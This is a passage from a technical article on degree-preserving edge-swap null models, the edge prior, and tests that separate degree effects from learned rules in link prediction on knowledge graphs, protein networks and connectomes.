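The difference matters when there are few attempts per edge and most of them fail. Each attempt picks a given edge with probability 2/E, where E is the number of edges. If a share s of attempts succeed, then after q attempts per edge, the share of edges that have never moved is about e^(−2qs). With 10 attempts per edge and nearly all of them successful, practically every edge has moved. If only a tenth succeed, about 14 percent have not. At that same success rate, 100 attempts per edge make the unmoved share negligible. Moving every edge is necessary for good mixing but does not guarantee it.

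Zietz and colleagues recommend swapping edges until the share of original edges still in the graph is close to its long-run value. One can also run several walks and check whether a statistic such as the number of triangles varies as much within each walk as between walks.

### Why dense graphs keep more of their edges

Even a fully randomized graph contains some of the original edges. If 60 percent of node pairs have an edge and all nodes have the same degree, each original edge is still present with probability 0.6 even after many swaps. More swaps are also rejected in dense graphs because the proposed edges often exist already, so it takes more attempts per edge to bring the share of original edges down to this level.

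Hubs further increase the share of original edges that a random graph keeps, because many of those edges join pairs that are likely to have an edge in any graph with the same degrees. In the five-node example, 4 of the 10 pairs have an edge, but a random graph with the same degrees keeps 57 percent of the triangle graph's edges on average. A node with an edge to every possible partner keeps all of its edges, because it can't lose one without its degree falling. Some nodes in the biomedical graph Hetionet are connected this way.

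Retained edges are therefore not necessarily a sign of too few swaps. They may be edges that the degrees largely determine.

### Bipartite graphs and knowledge graphs

Randomization should preserve the distinctions between types of nodes and edges in the data. In a bipartite graph of drugs and diseases, a swap may exchange the diseases of two edges, but it must not connect two drugs. Each drug then keeps its number of diseases, and each disease keeps its number of drugs.

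Zietz and colleagues recommend treating each relation in a knowledge graph as a separate network. Swapping (Bob, livesIn, London) and (Alice, livesIn, Paris) gives (Bob, livesIn, Paris) and (Alice, livesIn, London). All four entities keep their in-degree and out-degree for livesIn. A swap between different relations could produce a triple such as (Bob, livesIn, Dutch), and London would lose a livesIn edge.

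If the data records a symmetric relation such as marriage as two triples, one in each direction, swapping these triples separately will leave people married to someone who isn't married to them. Storing each marriage once and treating the relation as an undirected graph preserves the symmetry.

Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, tested whether a knowledge graph helped a program learn to find a key and open a door in a simple grid world. The experiment also used two shuffled versions of the graph that kept relation types and directions. One permuted heads and tails independently, and the other used degree-preserving edge swaps. One learner, which used the graph to rule out unsuitable actions, scored 0.38 with the correct graph, 0.29 with the permuted graph, 0.21 with the edge-swapped graph and 0.26 without a graph, where a higher score means faster learning. Keeping the degrees did not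 preserve the benefit, so the benefit depended on which heads went with which tails.

### What swaps destroy and what survives

Swaps remove most of the information about who connects to whom. Communities disappear, and triangles become only as common as the degrees alone would predict. In a knowledge graph, two nodes joined by a path through two relations are no longer especially likely to be joined by a third relation.

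Edge swaps preserve patterns that follow from the degrees. In the earlier example with 180 nodes of degree 2 and 20 hubs of degree 20, two hubs in a randomized graph still have about five common neighbors on average, while two low-degree nodes have fewer than 0.1. The common-neighbors score will therefore rank pairs of hubs above other pairs, even though the particular connections are random.

Logical rules can also keep some of their accuracy after edge swaps. Suppose a rule predicts which language a person speaks from the country they live in, and each person speaks one language. English accounts for 60 percent of both the predictions and the correct answers, and four other languages account for 10 percent each. If the rule was right 90 percent of the time in the real graph, after swapping its predictions still match the correct answers by chance with probability 0.6² + 4·0.1², or 0.40.

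A pattern can also survive shuffling because the graph is crowded. LaRuez and Rooney (2026), in *Preferential Attachment as a Simpliciality-Enforcing Mechanism in Hypergraphs*, studied data on groups of people, such as everyone on an e-mail or in close contact at the same moment. They measured the share of groups of three or more whose smaller subgroups had all been recorded too. They then exchanged members between groups of equal size, which keeps the number of groups each person belongs to. The share stayed close to its original value of 0.965 in a hospital and 0.996 in a village, but fell from 0.259 and 0.440 to nearly zero in two e-mail networks.

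The hospital data has 27,843 recorded groups among only 75 people, so almost any small subgroup is likely to occur. Replacing group members with people chosen uniformly at random also gave about the same result for the hospital and the village. The pattern in these two datasets therefore comes mainly from having many groups among few people, not from hubs.

### Other ways to build a null model

Edge swaps are one of several ways to randomize a graph while keeping every degree. Another, the curveball method, takes larger steps. It picks two nodes, pools the neighbors that only one of them has, and redistributes them at random between the two nodes so that both keep their degrees. De Clerck and colleagues report that it is generally faster than swapping edges one pair at a time.

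Another approach is stub matching, which cuts every edge into two halves and joins the halves at random. Many people call this the configuration model, but Fosdick and colleagues use that name for any uniform distribution over graphs with a fixed degree sequence, including the distribution that edge swaps sample from.

Stub matching keeps the degrees but can create self-loops and repeated edges. The eight half-edges in the five-node example can pair up in 105 ways, of which 49 produce at least one such edge. Deleting these edges lowers some degrees, especially those of hubs. Discarding any graph that contains such an edge and starting again gives a uniform sample, but can take far too long when the graph has large hubs.

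Other models preserve degrees only on average. The Chung–Lu model connects each pair of nodes independently with probability k(x)·k(y)/2E. In a directed or bipartite graph, the probability is the source's degree times the target's degree, divided by E. This works only if the hubs are small enough that the formula never exceeds 1. The actual degrees also vary from one random graph to the next, so a node with an expected degree of 1 has no edges in about 37 percent of graphs.

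Maximum-entropy models avoid probabilities above 1. They give each node a weight and set the odds of an edge to the product of its two nodes' weights. Fitting adjusts the weights until every node's expected degree equals its real degree. These models make the fewest additional assumptions of any that meet this condition.

De Clerck and colleagues prefer models that preserve degrees only on average when the data contains errors, since the recorded degrees may be wrong. Preserving exact degrees helps when measuring how much a link-prediction method gains from degree, because the randomized graph then gives the method the same degree information as the real one.

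### The edge prior

Zietz and colleagues use randomized graphs to estimate the probability that an edge connects two nodes, given only node degrees. They call this the edge prior. If n of R randomized graphs have an edge between a given pair of nodes, the pair's estimated edge prior is n/R.

In the five-node example, the edge prior can be calculated exactly by counting the seven graphs.

| Pair | Degrees | Graphs with the edge | Edge prior | Degree product / 2E |
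|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and 2 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 2 and 1 | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| D and E | 1 and 1 | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | 0.125 |

The edge priors would be the same if the real graph were one of the paths, because they depend on the graph's degree sequence and not on which edges it has. For any node, the edge priors of its pairs add up to its degree. For A they are 5/7, 5/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which add up to 2, its degree.

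Larger graphs require sampling. With 100 randomized graphs, an estimated edge prior of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.05. A pair with an edge prior of 0.001 will probably not be connected in any of the 100 graphs. Pairs with the same two degrees have the same edge prior, so Zietz and colleagues pool them to get better estimates, a method they call degree grouping.

### Approximating the edge prior

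Making many randomized graphs takes time, so Zietz and colleagues also looked for a formula. Let u be the degree of the source node, v the degree of the target node and E the number of edges in a directed or bipartite network. Their first attempt treats each node pair as if it were independent of the others.

1. If the pair has no edge, a swap can create one by picking one of the source's u edges and one of the target's v edges. There are u·v ways to do this.
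2. If the pair has an edge, a swap can remove it by picking that edge and any edge that touches neither node. There are E − u − v + 1 ways to do this.
3. In the long run, the share of time that the pair has an edge is the number of ways to create it divided by the sum of both numbers:

P = u·v / (u·v + E − u − v + 1).

This formula ignores the fact that many swaps are invalid, and Zietz and colleagues found it a poor approximation in many cases. They replaced it with

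P = u·v / √((u·v)² + (E − u − v + 1)²).

For two nodes with degrees u = 100 and v = 50 in a network with E = 10,000 edges, u·v is 5,000 and E − u − v + 1 is 9,851. The first formula gives 5,000/14,851, or 0.34. The second gives 5,000/11,047, or 0.45. Dividing the degree product by the number of edges, as in the Chung–Lu model, gives 0.50.

| Degrees | Degree product / E | First formula | Second formula |
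|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 200 and 100 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The three formulas agree for low degrees and differ for hubs, where the degree product can give an impossible probability.

The second formula isn't properly derived as a probability. For the pair with degrees 100 and 50, calculating the chance of no edge in the same way would give two chances of 0.45 and 0.89, which add to more than 1. Zietz and colleagues chose this formula because it fits the results of actual swaps much better.

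The correct value also depends on the degrees of the other nodes, which neither formula uses. If all the other nodes have degree 1, counting the possible graphs shows that the first formula is exact, so the correct value for degrees 100 and 50 is 0.34. In a network with many hubs, the first formula is too low. A swap that removes an edge between two hubs must connect each of them to a new node, but they often already have edges to the other hubs, so many of these swaps are invalid.

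In a bipartite version of the earlier example, each side has 180 nodes of degree 2 and 20 hubs of degree 20, for a total of 760 edges. A maximum-entropy model, which should be close to the edge prior here, gives a probability of about 0.47 for an edge between two hubs on opposite sides. The first formula gives 0.36, the second 0.49 and the degree product 0.53. The second formula is therefore not exact, but it works well in the kind of network where degree matters most.

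### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of edges. For example, about 20 percent of pairs with a score of 0.2 should have an edge.

Zietz and colleagues tested three scores on 20 networks from Hetionet: the edge prior estimated from swaps, their second formula, and the degree product rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The edge prior was very well calibrated on all 20 networks, and better calibrated than the other two scores. This was also true when they calculated it from a random 70 percent of the edges. Calibration got worse when they applied the scores to separately collected networks with different degrees.

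The AUCs of the three scores never differed by more than 0.027. AUC depends only on the order of the pairs, and all three scores rank pairs with high degrees first. In the five-node example, the edge prior and the degree product put the pairs in the same order, so their AUCs are identical. But the edge priors of all ten pairs sum to 4, the actual number of edges, while the degree products divided by 2E sum to only about 3.1.

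The difference matters when the score is used as a probability. Suppose a model estimates a 0.50 probability that a drug treats a disease. If the edge prior is 0.45, the model has added little to what the degrees already imply. If the prior is 0.05, the model either has found much stronger evidence for the link or is overconfident. The ranking of the pairs alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

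The comparison is somewhat unfair to the degree product, because rescaling it to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability estimate. Dividing it by the number of edges would have been a more natural choice, at least for pairs without large hubs.

The edge priors for a real network always add up to the right number of edges, but they could still be too high for some pairs of nodes and too low for others. If hubs tended not to connect to each other, for instance, pairs of hubs would have fewer edges than the edge prior predicts. The good calibration on Hetionet therefore suggests that its nodes of given degrees connect about as often as they would by chance.

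## Using randomized graphs to tell degree from rules

Each node in a swapped graph has the same degree as in the real graph, but the connections are otherwise random. If a method scores about as well on a swapped graph as on the real one, degree is enough to explain its score. If it scores much better on the real graph, it must be using something that the swaps destroyed. Researchers make this comparison in three ways, which support different conclusions.

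### Three tests

| Test | Input | Edges to predict | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge prior | Degrees only | Real edges | How well degree alone does on this test |
| Swapped features | A swapped graph | Real edges | How much of a feature's score its dependence on degree can produce |
| Retraining | Part of a swapped graph | The hidden edges of that swapped graph | How well a model does when degree is all there is to learn |

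The edge-prior test involves no trained model, so its result describes the test set. The test scores each pair by its edge prior, the share of swapped graphs in which the pair has an edge, and measures how well these scores separate real edges from negative pairs. If the edge prior has an AUC of 0.95, a model's AUC of 0.95 is not evidence that the model learned anything beyond degree, although it may have used other information to reach that score.

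Gillis and Pavlidis used an early form of this control in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (2011). They built artificial networks by joining genes whose degrees had a high product, then ran programs that predict gene function on these networks. Of all the combinations of program and data they tried, GeneMANIA with real protein interactions predicted biological pathways best, but it did only slightly better than GeneMANIA with the degree-only network. Another program, using data on which genes are active together, clearly beat its degree-only control but had lower scores overall.

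The swapped-features test computes a score such as common neighbors on a swapped graph and uses it to predict the edges of the real graph. A thoroughly swapped graph contains no information about the real edges except through the degrees, so any AUC above 0.5 comes from the feature's dependence on degree. Computing the same feature on the real graph gives a second AUC for comparison. Too few swaps spoil the test by leaving real edges that the feature can use.

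The retraining test suits embeddings and graph neural networks, whose parameters depend on the graph. The evaluator hides some edges of a swapped graph, trains the model from scratch on the rest and tests it on the hidden edges. The swapped graph contains no pattern other than its degrees, so if the model scores higher than degree alone allows, that suggests a leak or incomplete swapping. The score measures only how well the model can predict edges from degree, and the same model may learn rules when it trains on the real graph, which contains them.

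### Retraining on rewired protein networks

*Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) combined the last two designs by retraining models on rewired data and testing them on real pairs. The models predict from two proteins' amino-acid sequences whether the proteins interact, typically with published accuracies of 95 to 99 percent. Bernett and colleagues rewired the training interactions so that each protein kept its expected degree but had biologically meaningless partners. After retraining, the six deep-learning models they tested performed only slightly worse.

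The negative pairs help to explain this. In two of the seven datasets, the negatives came from uniform sampling, and most proteins appeared either only in positive pairs or only in negative ones. In one of these datasets, such one-sided proteins covered 87 percent of the positive test pairs and 86 percent of the negative ones. A model that got all of these right and guessed the rest would have an accuracy of

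(0.87 + 0.86)/2 + 0.5·(0.13 + 0.14)/2 = 0.93,

which is close to what most of the methods achieved. Similar sequences were a second shortcut. When the researchers divided the proteins so that training and test sequences were dissimilar and no protein occurred in both, every model did no better than guessing.

### The edge prior on 20 biomedical networks

Zietz and colleagues applied the edge-prior test to 20 networks from Hetionet, each with at least 2,000 edges. They first tested how well the edge prior could reconstruct the network whose degrees it used, counting every unconnected pair as a negative. The AUC was at least 0.95 in 17 of the 20 networks. They then computed the edge prior from a random 70 percent of the edges and used it to predict the other 30 percent, and the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 networks.

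Predicting hidden edges is the fairer test, because an edge that stays in the graph raises its own score. But the drop from 17 to 14 does not measure this effect, because the two counts use different cut-offs.

The reconstruction scores ranged from 0.770, for the network of diseases and the body parts they affect, to 0.997, for the network of compounds and the genes they make less active. The second network has 21,102 edges for 1,552 compounds and 20,945 genes. The average gene has about one edge, so many genes probably have none. Any pair that includes a gene with no edges has an edge prior of zero and ranks below every real edge. If 60 percent of the negatives were such pairs and the AUC among the remaining pairs were 0.90, the overall AUC would be 0.6 + 0.4·0.90 = 0.96. Part of a very high score may therefore come from ranking pairs low because one node has no edges.

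Because the edge prior already has an AUC of 0.997 on this network, even a method that found every real rule could beat it by at most 0.003. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a method ignores structure. Degree-matched negatives leave more room for a method that does use structure to outscore the edge prior.

### Five features on the STRING network

Zietz and colleagues also ran the swapped-features test on STRING, a database of protein interactions drawn partly from the scientific literature. Their version has 3,992 proteins and 364,743 edges, an average of about 183 neighbors per protein. The edge prior reconstructed this network with an AUC of 0.797. They compared this baseline with five features, each computed on the real network and on 100 swapped networks.

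- The preferential attachment score did as well as the edge prior on both the real and the swapped networks. This is what one would expect, since swaps do not change any degree product.
- Adamic–Adar came close to the edge prior on swapped networks and did much better on the real one. It captures nearly all of the information in degree and adds information about shared neighbors.
- The Jaccard coefficient did worse than the edge prior on swapped networks, so it captures degree only imperfectly. It did better on the real network than on the swapped ones.
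- Resource allocation also did better on the real network, so it too uses more than degree.
- Random walk with restart did better on the real network as well. This feature follows a walker that starts at one protein, moves along random edges and regularly jumps back to the start. The score for a second protein is the share of time the walker spends there.

Adamic–Adar follows degree closely because well-connected nodes share many neighbors even after swapping. In this network, two proteins of average degree would share roughly eight or more, and the expected number grows with the product of their degrees. Jaccard ranks pairs differently because it divides the number of shared neighbors by the total number of different neighbors. Two proteins of degree 100 have the same degree product as a pair with degrees 20 and 500, so the expected number of shared neighbors is about the same for both pairs.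 But the first pair has at most 200 different neighbors and the second up to 520, so Jaccard ranks the first pair higher.

The features were computed on a network that still contained the edges being predicted, which affects some features more than others. An edge between x and y does not add a common neighbor, so it does not change their Adamic–Adar or resource allocation score. It slightly lowers their Jaccard coefficient, because x and y now count among the neighbors in the denominator. A random walk with restart, however, can cross the edge directly, so part of that feature's advantage on the real network comes from the edge being predicted. A test with hidden edges would remove that part.

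### Why the gap is not a percentage split

Zietz and colleagues describe their framework as dividing performance into the proportions due to degree and to specific connections. The two kinds of information overlap in what they can predict, so a proportion calculated by comparing how far the swapped and real scores lie above 0.5 depends on which kind the evaluator removes.

Suppose a model uses two independent clues, degree and closed triangles, and each clue alone gives an AUC of 0.80. If both are normally distributed with the same spread in positive and negative pairs, and the single-clue AUCs are Φ(a) and Φ(b), the best combination has an AUC of

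Φ(√(a² + b²)).

Here a and b are both 0.84, so the combined AUC is 0.88. Swapping edges removes the triangles and lowers the AUC to 0.80. Degree then seems to account for 0.30 of the model's 0.38 gain over guessing, or 78 percent. An evaluator who removed the degree signal instead would also get 0.80 and attribute 78 percent of the gain to triangles. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to more than 150 percent. The swaps measure how much the model gains from triangles when it already has degree.

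The result also depends on the choice of null model. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) studied networks with the fixed wiring of human brains and estimated how much of adult wiring's apparent advantage came from where the strong and weak connections were. The estimate was 40 percent with a degree-preserving null model, and 77 and 79 percent with two others that were also designed to match each brain region's total connection strength.

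It is safer to report the real score, the swapped scores and their spread. If the real graph scores higher than all R swapped graphs, the probability of this under the null model is about 1/(R + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 swapped graphs and 0.001 for 1,000. A small probability means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the random graphs, but the gap may still be small.

### One rule before and after swapping

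The same comparison works for a single rule. For example, the earlier composition rule predicts that people speak the languages of the country they live in. If its conditions match 1,000 person-language pairs, and 800 of these pairs have a *speaks* edge in the real graph, the rule's confidence is 0.8.

Next, we swap the edges of *speaks*, the relation in the rule's conclusion (its head relation). We leave *livesIn* and *isSpokenIn* unchanged, so the rule's conditions still match the same 1,000 pairs. Suppose that, on average over many swapped graphs, only 300 of these pairs have a *speaks* edge.

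The 0.3 is the average edge prior of the matched pairs, which is the confidence the rule would have if each person kept their number of languages and each language its number of speakers, but who spoke what were otherwise random. It can be this high because the rule's conditions often match people with common languages. The difference of 0.5 means that 500 more of the matched pairs have an edge than the degrees predict. Where people live therefore helps predict which languages they speak, beyond how common each language is.

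The difference is an average over all matched pairs, so we cannot use it to divide the correct predictions into 300 due to luck and 500 due to the rule. For example, someone in London may speak English because they live there, even if the edge prior for that pair is 0.9.

Three invented rules show why confidence alone can mislead:

| Rule | Confidence in the real graph | After swapping the head relation | Difference |
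|---|---|---|---|
| The composition rule above | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A rule that almost always predicts English | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| A rule that predicts rare languages | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The first two rules have equal confidence, and the third has much lower confidence. The comparison with swapped graphs shows that the second rule is almost no more accurate than the degrees alone would make it, while the third makes many mistakes but is 35 times as accurate as the degrees alone would make it. A rule with no conditions, such as "everyone speaks English", has a difference of exactly zero because its confidence depends only on the number of English speakers, which swaps preserve.

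Swapping the edges of a relation in the rule's conditions would test something different. If *livesIn* edges are swapped, people move to different countries but keep their languages, so the conditions match a new set of pairs. An evaluator therefore needs to report which relation was swapped.

### Planting a known rule

Nobody knows every rule that generated the edges in a real graph, so researchers can plant a pattern in synthetic data and check whether a model finds it.

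In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) built graphs of 10,000 entities around a composition rule. The simplest contained 2,499 separate triangles and no hubs. Each triangle had an edge of relation 1 from A to B, one of relation 2 from B to C and one of relation 3 from A to C. They trained the embedding model TransE on a random 80 percent of the triangle edges and tested it on the rest. The rule can recover a hidden edge only if the other two edges of its triangle are in the training data, which has probability 0.8², so the highest mean reciprocal rank they could expect was about 0.64.

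TransE can represent this rule by learning relation vectors for which the first plus the second equals the third. As a control, the researchers froze the relation vectors at random values, so the model could learn only the entities' positions. They also added random edges as noise.

| Random edges per triangle edge | TransE | TransE with frozen relation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 |
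| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| More than 20, with two planted rules | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Without noise, the frozen model did almost as well as the full one, even though it could not learn the rule. It probably succeeded by placing the three members of each triangle close together, so the nearest entity was usually the right answer. A high score on a graph with a perfect rule is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the rule. With more noise, nearness became less reliable and the relation vectors mattered more.

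The vectors are better evidence. In the graph without noise, the sum of the first two vectors differed from the third by 2 percent of the average vector length. The mismatch grew to 6 percent with one random edge per triangle edge and to 73 percent with three. Three unrelated vectors of equal length would typically give a mismatch of about 173 percent. TransE recovered the rule almost exactly in the cleaner graphs and only partly in the noisier ones.

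Douglas and colleagues also used real data to test a model that cannot learn rules. It ignores the head and scores a tail by how well it suits the relation. On a benchmark with 2.5 million Wikidata entities, this model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for TransE. When half of the negatives were tails that are common in the relation, both scored 0.13. Of the five embedding models tested, only PairRE, with 0.28, clearly beat the model that ignores the head in this harder version. So although TransE can learn a composition rule, its score on this benchmark is not evidence that it learned one there.

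In *Exploring the Limits of Few-Shot Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, Jambor, Teru and colleagues (2021) studied a harder setting, in which a model is given only a few example triples of a new relation before it has to predict others. They trained four models on two standard benchmarks, then tested them on artificial relations with two kinds of planted pattern.

The structural relations followed a logical rule. For a symmetric relation, the researchers drew random pairs of entities and joined each pair in both directions. For a transitive relation, they drew three entities at a time and added edges from the first to the second, from the second to the third and from the first to the third. For the positional relations, which had no such rule, they divided the graph into communities, groups of entities with many edges among themselves, and joined random pairs from the same community.

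All four models did better on the positional relations than on the structural ones. Even on the real benchmarks, much of their performance did not depend on the examples. A version that ignored the examples and used the same vector for every relation had a hits@10 of 0.34 on one benchmark, compared with 0.46 for the full model with one example. The models failed on structural relations partly because a few random triples rarely contain enough evidence of transitivity for any model to detect it.

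These experiments do more to separate rules from communities than to separate rules from degree. The structural relations have no hubs. In the positional relations, each community is equally likely to be drawn, so entities in small communities get more edges, and degree could help slightly in predicting those relations.

### Synthetic graphs with a known best score

A low score on synthetic data may mean that a method missed the pattern or that most edges were unpredictable. Vlaskin and Altmann (2024), in *Synthetic graphs for link prediction benchmarking*, designed graphs for which they could calculate the best possible AUC. Each graph contains many copies of a regular structure, such as a square lattice or a clique (a group of nodes that are all connected to each other). "Bridge" nodes connect to random nodes in these structures.

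An ideal method would predict every edge within a structure, but could only guess which structure nodes a bridge node connects to. Let s be the share of edges that lie within structures, and q the share of unconnected pairs that consist of a bridge node and a structure node. A comparison between a positive and a negative pair is then a coin toss with probability (1 − s)·q, and the ideal method wins all the others. Its AUC is therefore

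1 − ½·(1 − s)·q.

With s = 0.75 and q = 0.4, the best possible AUC on this graph is 0.95 rather than 1, so a method with an AUC of 0.90 would be only 0.05 below the limit.

Vlaskin and Altmann compared four methods, and each recovered different patterns. Adamic–Adar did about as well as node2vec and GraphSAGE when the structures were cliques. Its AUC was 0.5 on square lattices, which have no triangles, and rose when the researchers added diagonals that created triangles.

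The stochastic block model sorts nodes into groups and estimates one edge probability for each pair of groups. Its score approached the best possible score as the number of structures grew, but it cannot fully describe the pattern inside a lattice. Node2vec and GraphSAGE scored about the same regardless of the number of structures, which suggests that both methods relied mainly on local patterns. No method was best on every graph, so a method's failure to recover one planted pattern does not show that it relies on degree.

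Planted patterns also need to be new at test time. In the PATTERN benchmark, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that looking up the 100 patterns from the training data gave 96.6 percent accuracy, higher than any published network's. On newly drawn patterns, the same lookup scored 50.6 percent, about the same as guessing.

### Shuffled knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning

Two lines of work from 2026 applied degree-preserving controls outside link prediction. One was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Syed's key-and-door experiments, introduced earlier, also included a neural-network learner that used a knowledge graph to rule out unsuitable actions. Its score, the area under its learning curve, was 0.69 with the correct graph and 0.39 with no graph. Shuffling the graph's heads and tails reduced the score to 0.34, even though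 every entity kept the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges.

As with the learner described earlier, degree did not explain the benefit. A randomized graph also isn't necessarily neutral. The correct graph beat the shuffled graph by 0.35 but beat having no graph by only 0.30, possibly because false facts mislead the learner. When Syed deliberately corrupted the three facts that the task required, the graph blocked 82 percent of opportunities for essential actions. A comparison with no graph is therefore needed to separate the value of correct connections from the harm of wrong ones.

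### Rewired connectomes

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers build artificial neural networks with the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and compare them with rewired versions to find out whether the real wiring helps.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system to recognize the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, its error was 0.51, compared with 0.70 for a random graph with the same number of edges. But both networks had started from parameters trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random parameters instead, the difference in error almost vanished, and the real wiring's advantage in lower neural activity shrank from 1.21 to 0.03. That remaining advantage disappeared when the random graph also preserved each node's degree.

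Most of the apparent benefit thus came from the starting parameters, so degree could explain little of it. The degree-preserving control was also weak because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps in a graph with about 1.5 million edges, which would leave roughly 72 percent of the edges unchanged. Training stopped after ten steps, so the experiment does not show how the networks would compare when fully trained.

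Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, mixed their graphs much more thoroughly and got the opposite result. They made five successful swaps per edge, which left about 0.6 percent of the 25.6 million original edges in place, and trained the real and rewired networks from random starting weights. On addition problems with sums of at most 100, the real network was right 92.8 percent of the time and the rewired networks 67.9 percent. On a task that matched descriptions to sequences of sensations, the figures were 61.6 and 44.2 percent. In a further comparison on the second task, the real network beat all 20 rewired networks.

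The two studies used different data, tasks and training lengths, so they do not directly contradict each other. The second is much better evidence that something beyond degree can matter, because its rewired graphs shared almost no edges with the original.

The choice of training settings can also create a gap. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, studied what happens when researchers tune a model until it works on the real graph and then reuse those settings for the rewired ones. Suppose the two graphs are equally good and their scores across settings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. If the researchers keep only the settings that score best on the real graph, its expected advantage is

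σ·(1 − ρ)·λ,

where λ grows as the selection becomes stricter. For the top 10 percent of settings, λ is 1.75. With σ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.5, the real graph would appear to be ahead by 0.026 without being any better. The retraining test for link prediction has the same problem if the swapped graphs inherit the learning rate, number of layers and other settings chosen on the real graph. Tuning the model separately on each graph avoids it.

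### Other patterns that swaps destroy

If a method scores lower after edge swapping, it used something beyond the degree sequence, though not necessarily a rule. Swapping erases communities too, so a model that has learned only that nodes in the same community tend to connect will do worse on a swapped graph. In experiments by Jambor and colleagues, models did better with this kind of information than with logical rules.

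The missing information may even concern degree. Swaps preserve how many edges each node has, but not whether hubs tend to connect to other hubs. *Usefulness and limitations of dK random graph models to predict interactions* (2009) compared models that matched more and more features of a biological network. A model that matched the degrees predicted protein interactions better than one that matched only the number of edges. A third model, which also matched how often nodes of one degree connect to nodes of another, did better still. A method that learned only how often different degrees connect would beat the edge prior without using any rule about particular nodes.

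Cho and colleagues' rewired graphs differed from the real connectome in several such ways. About 30 percent of the real connections had a matching connection in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5 percent after rewiring. The shortest routes from sensory neurons to output neurons averaged 2.55 steps in the real network and 1.38 after rewiring. Either difference could have contributed to the gap in accuracy. Because direct shortcuts from sensory to motor neurons can affect connectome comparisons, *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) added null models that leave the connections at this boundary unchanged.

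Stricter null models preserve more of the graph, which can narrow down what causes a property. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) added a control that kept the pattern of connections between classes of neurons and randomized only the finer wiring. If a property survives this control, the pattern of connections between classes is enough to explain it.

We can test the language rule in the same way. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 in the real graph, 0.3 after ordinary swaps and 0.6 when people exchange languages only with others on the same continent. Knowing the continent raises the expected confidence from 0.3 to 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 requires more specific information. If people exchanged languages only within their own country, the confidence would stay at 0.8, because each country would keep the same number of speakers of each language. The country is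 therefore enough to explain the confidence, as the rule's conditions imply.

This result is about the data, and a model trained on the data may still have learned something else, such as a link between language and employer. A more direct check is to change only the edges the rule uses, such as Bob's *livesIn* edge in the earlier example, and see whether the model's scores for Dutch and Portuguese change.

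## When degree is real information and when it fails to transfer

A model that relies mainly on degree can still make useful predictions, but only if the nodes with many recorded edges also have many of the edges the model is supposed to find.

### The case for using degree

Some hubs really do have more connections than other nodes. Chaperones, which help other proteins fold, are a likely example because most human proteins need such help. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) found many chaperones among the hubs of a protein network after applying one correction for uneven testing.

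New edges can favor well-connected nodes. A scientist who has worked with many people will probably work with more. If the aim is to forecast the next recorded edge, even differences in how much genes have been studied are useful, because researchers will probably keep publishing on the genes they already study most.

Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, tested how well degree alone predicts which drugs treat which diseases. They hid a tenth of the 8,946 known treatments in a network of 2,620 drugs and 1,669 diseases. The degree product had an AUC of 0.72, and 4.7 percent of its top 100 pairs were correct, compared with about 0.02 percent for random guessing. The highest AUC, 0.95, came from a version of the stochastic block model that combines node groups with node degrees.

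But singular value decomposition, which summarizes the table of drugs and diseases with a few patterns, got 73 of its top 100 pairs right. Degree therefore narrows the search but is a poor way to pick particular treatments.

### Study bias

A node's recorded degree also reflects how much researchers have studied it. Zietz and colleagues call this inspection bias. In networks built from small experiments on chosen genes, a gene's degree correlates strongly with the number of publications that mention it, but the correlation is weak in a systematic map of protein interactions. Many proteins with few interactions in the literature are therefore probably understudied rather than isolated.

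Testing a model on randomly hidden edges cannot reveal whether a protein's degree reflects how many partners it has or how often researchers have tested it. If researchers have tested one protein ten times as often as another, the first will tend to have more edges in both the training graph and the test set. Degree then predicts the hidden edges well, even if the two proteins have the same number of partners in the cell.

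### The transfer test

Zietz and colleagues tested whether degree in one network predicts edges in another with largely the same nodes, using the edge prior calculated from the first network. Two of the three comparisons used a network drawn from the literature to predict one drawn from systematic experiments. One covered protein interactions, and the other covered transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and their target genes. The third used co-authorship of bioinformatics preprints before 2018 to predict later co-authorship.

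| Relationship | Edges in the first network | Edges in the second network | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 364,743 | 12,913 | about 0.5 |
| Transcription factors and targets | 3,496 | 29,177 | 0.59 |
| Co-authorship | 43,691 | 44,963 (all years) | 0.75 |

The edge prior reconstructed STRING, the literature-derived protein network, with an AUC of 0.80, but the same degrees did no better than guessing on the systematic network.

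The difference in size does not explain this failure, because multiplying every degree by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. What matters is whether the same nodes are hubs in both networks. The earlier log-normal formula can be extended to show this. Let c be the correlation between a node's log degrees in the two networks, and σ the standard deviation of log degree in the network to be predicted. Nodes at the ends of that network's edges have an average log degree σ² above the mean there. In the first network, their average is c·σ standard deviations above the mean. The same steps as before then give

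AUC = Φ(c·σ).

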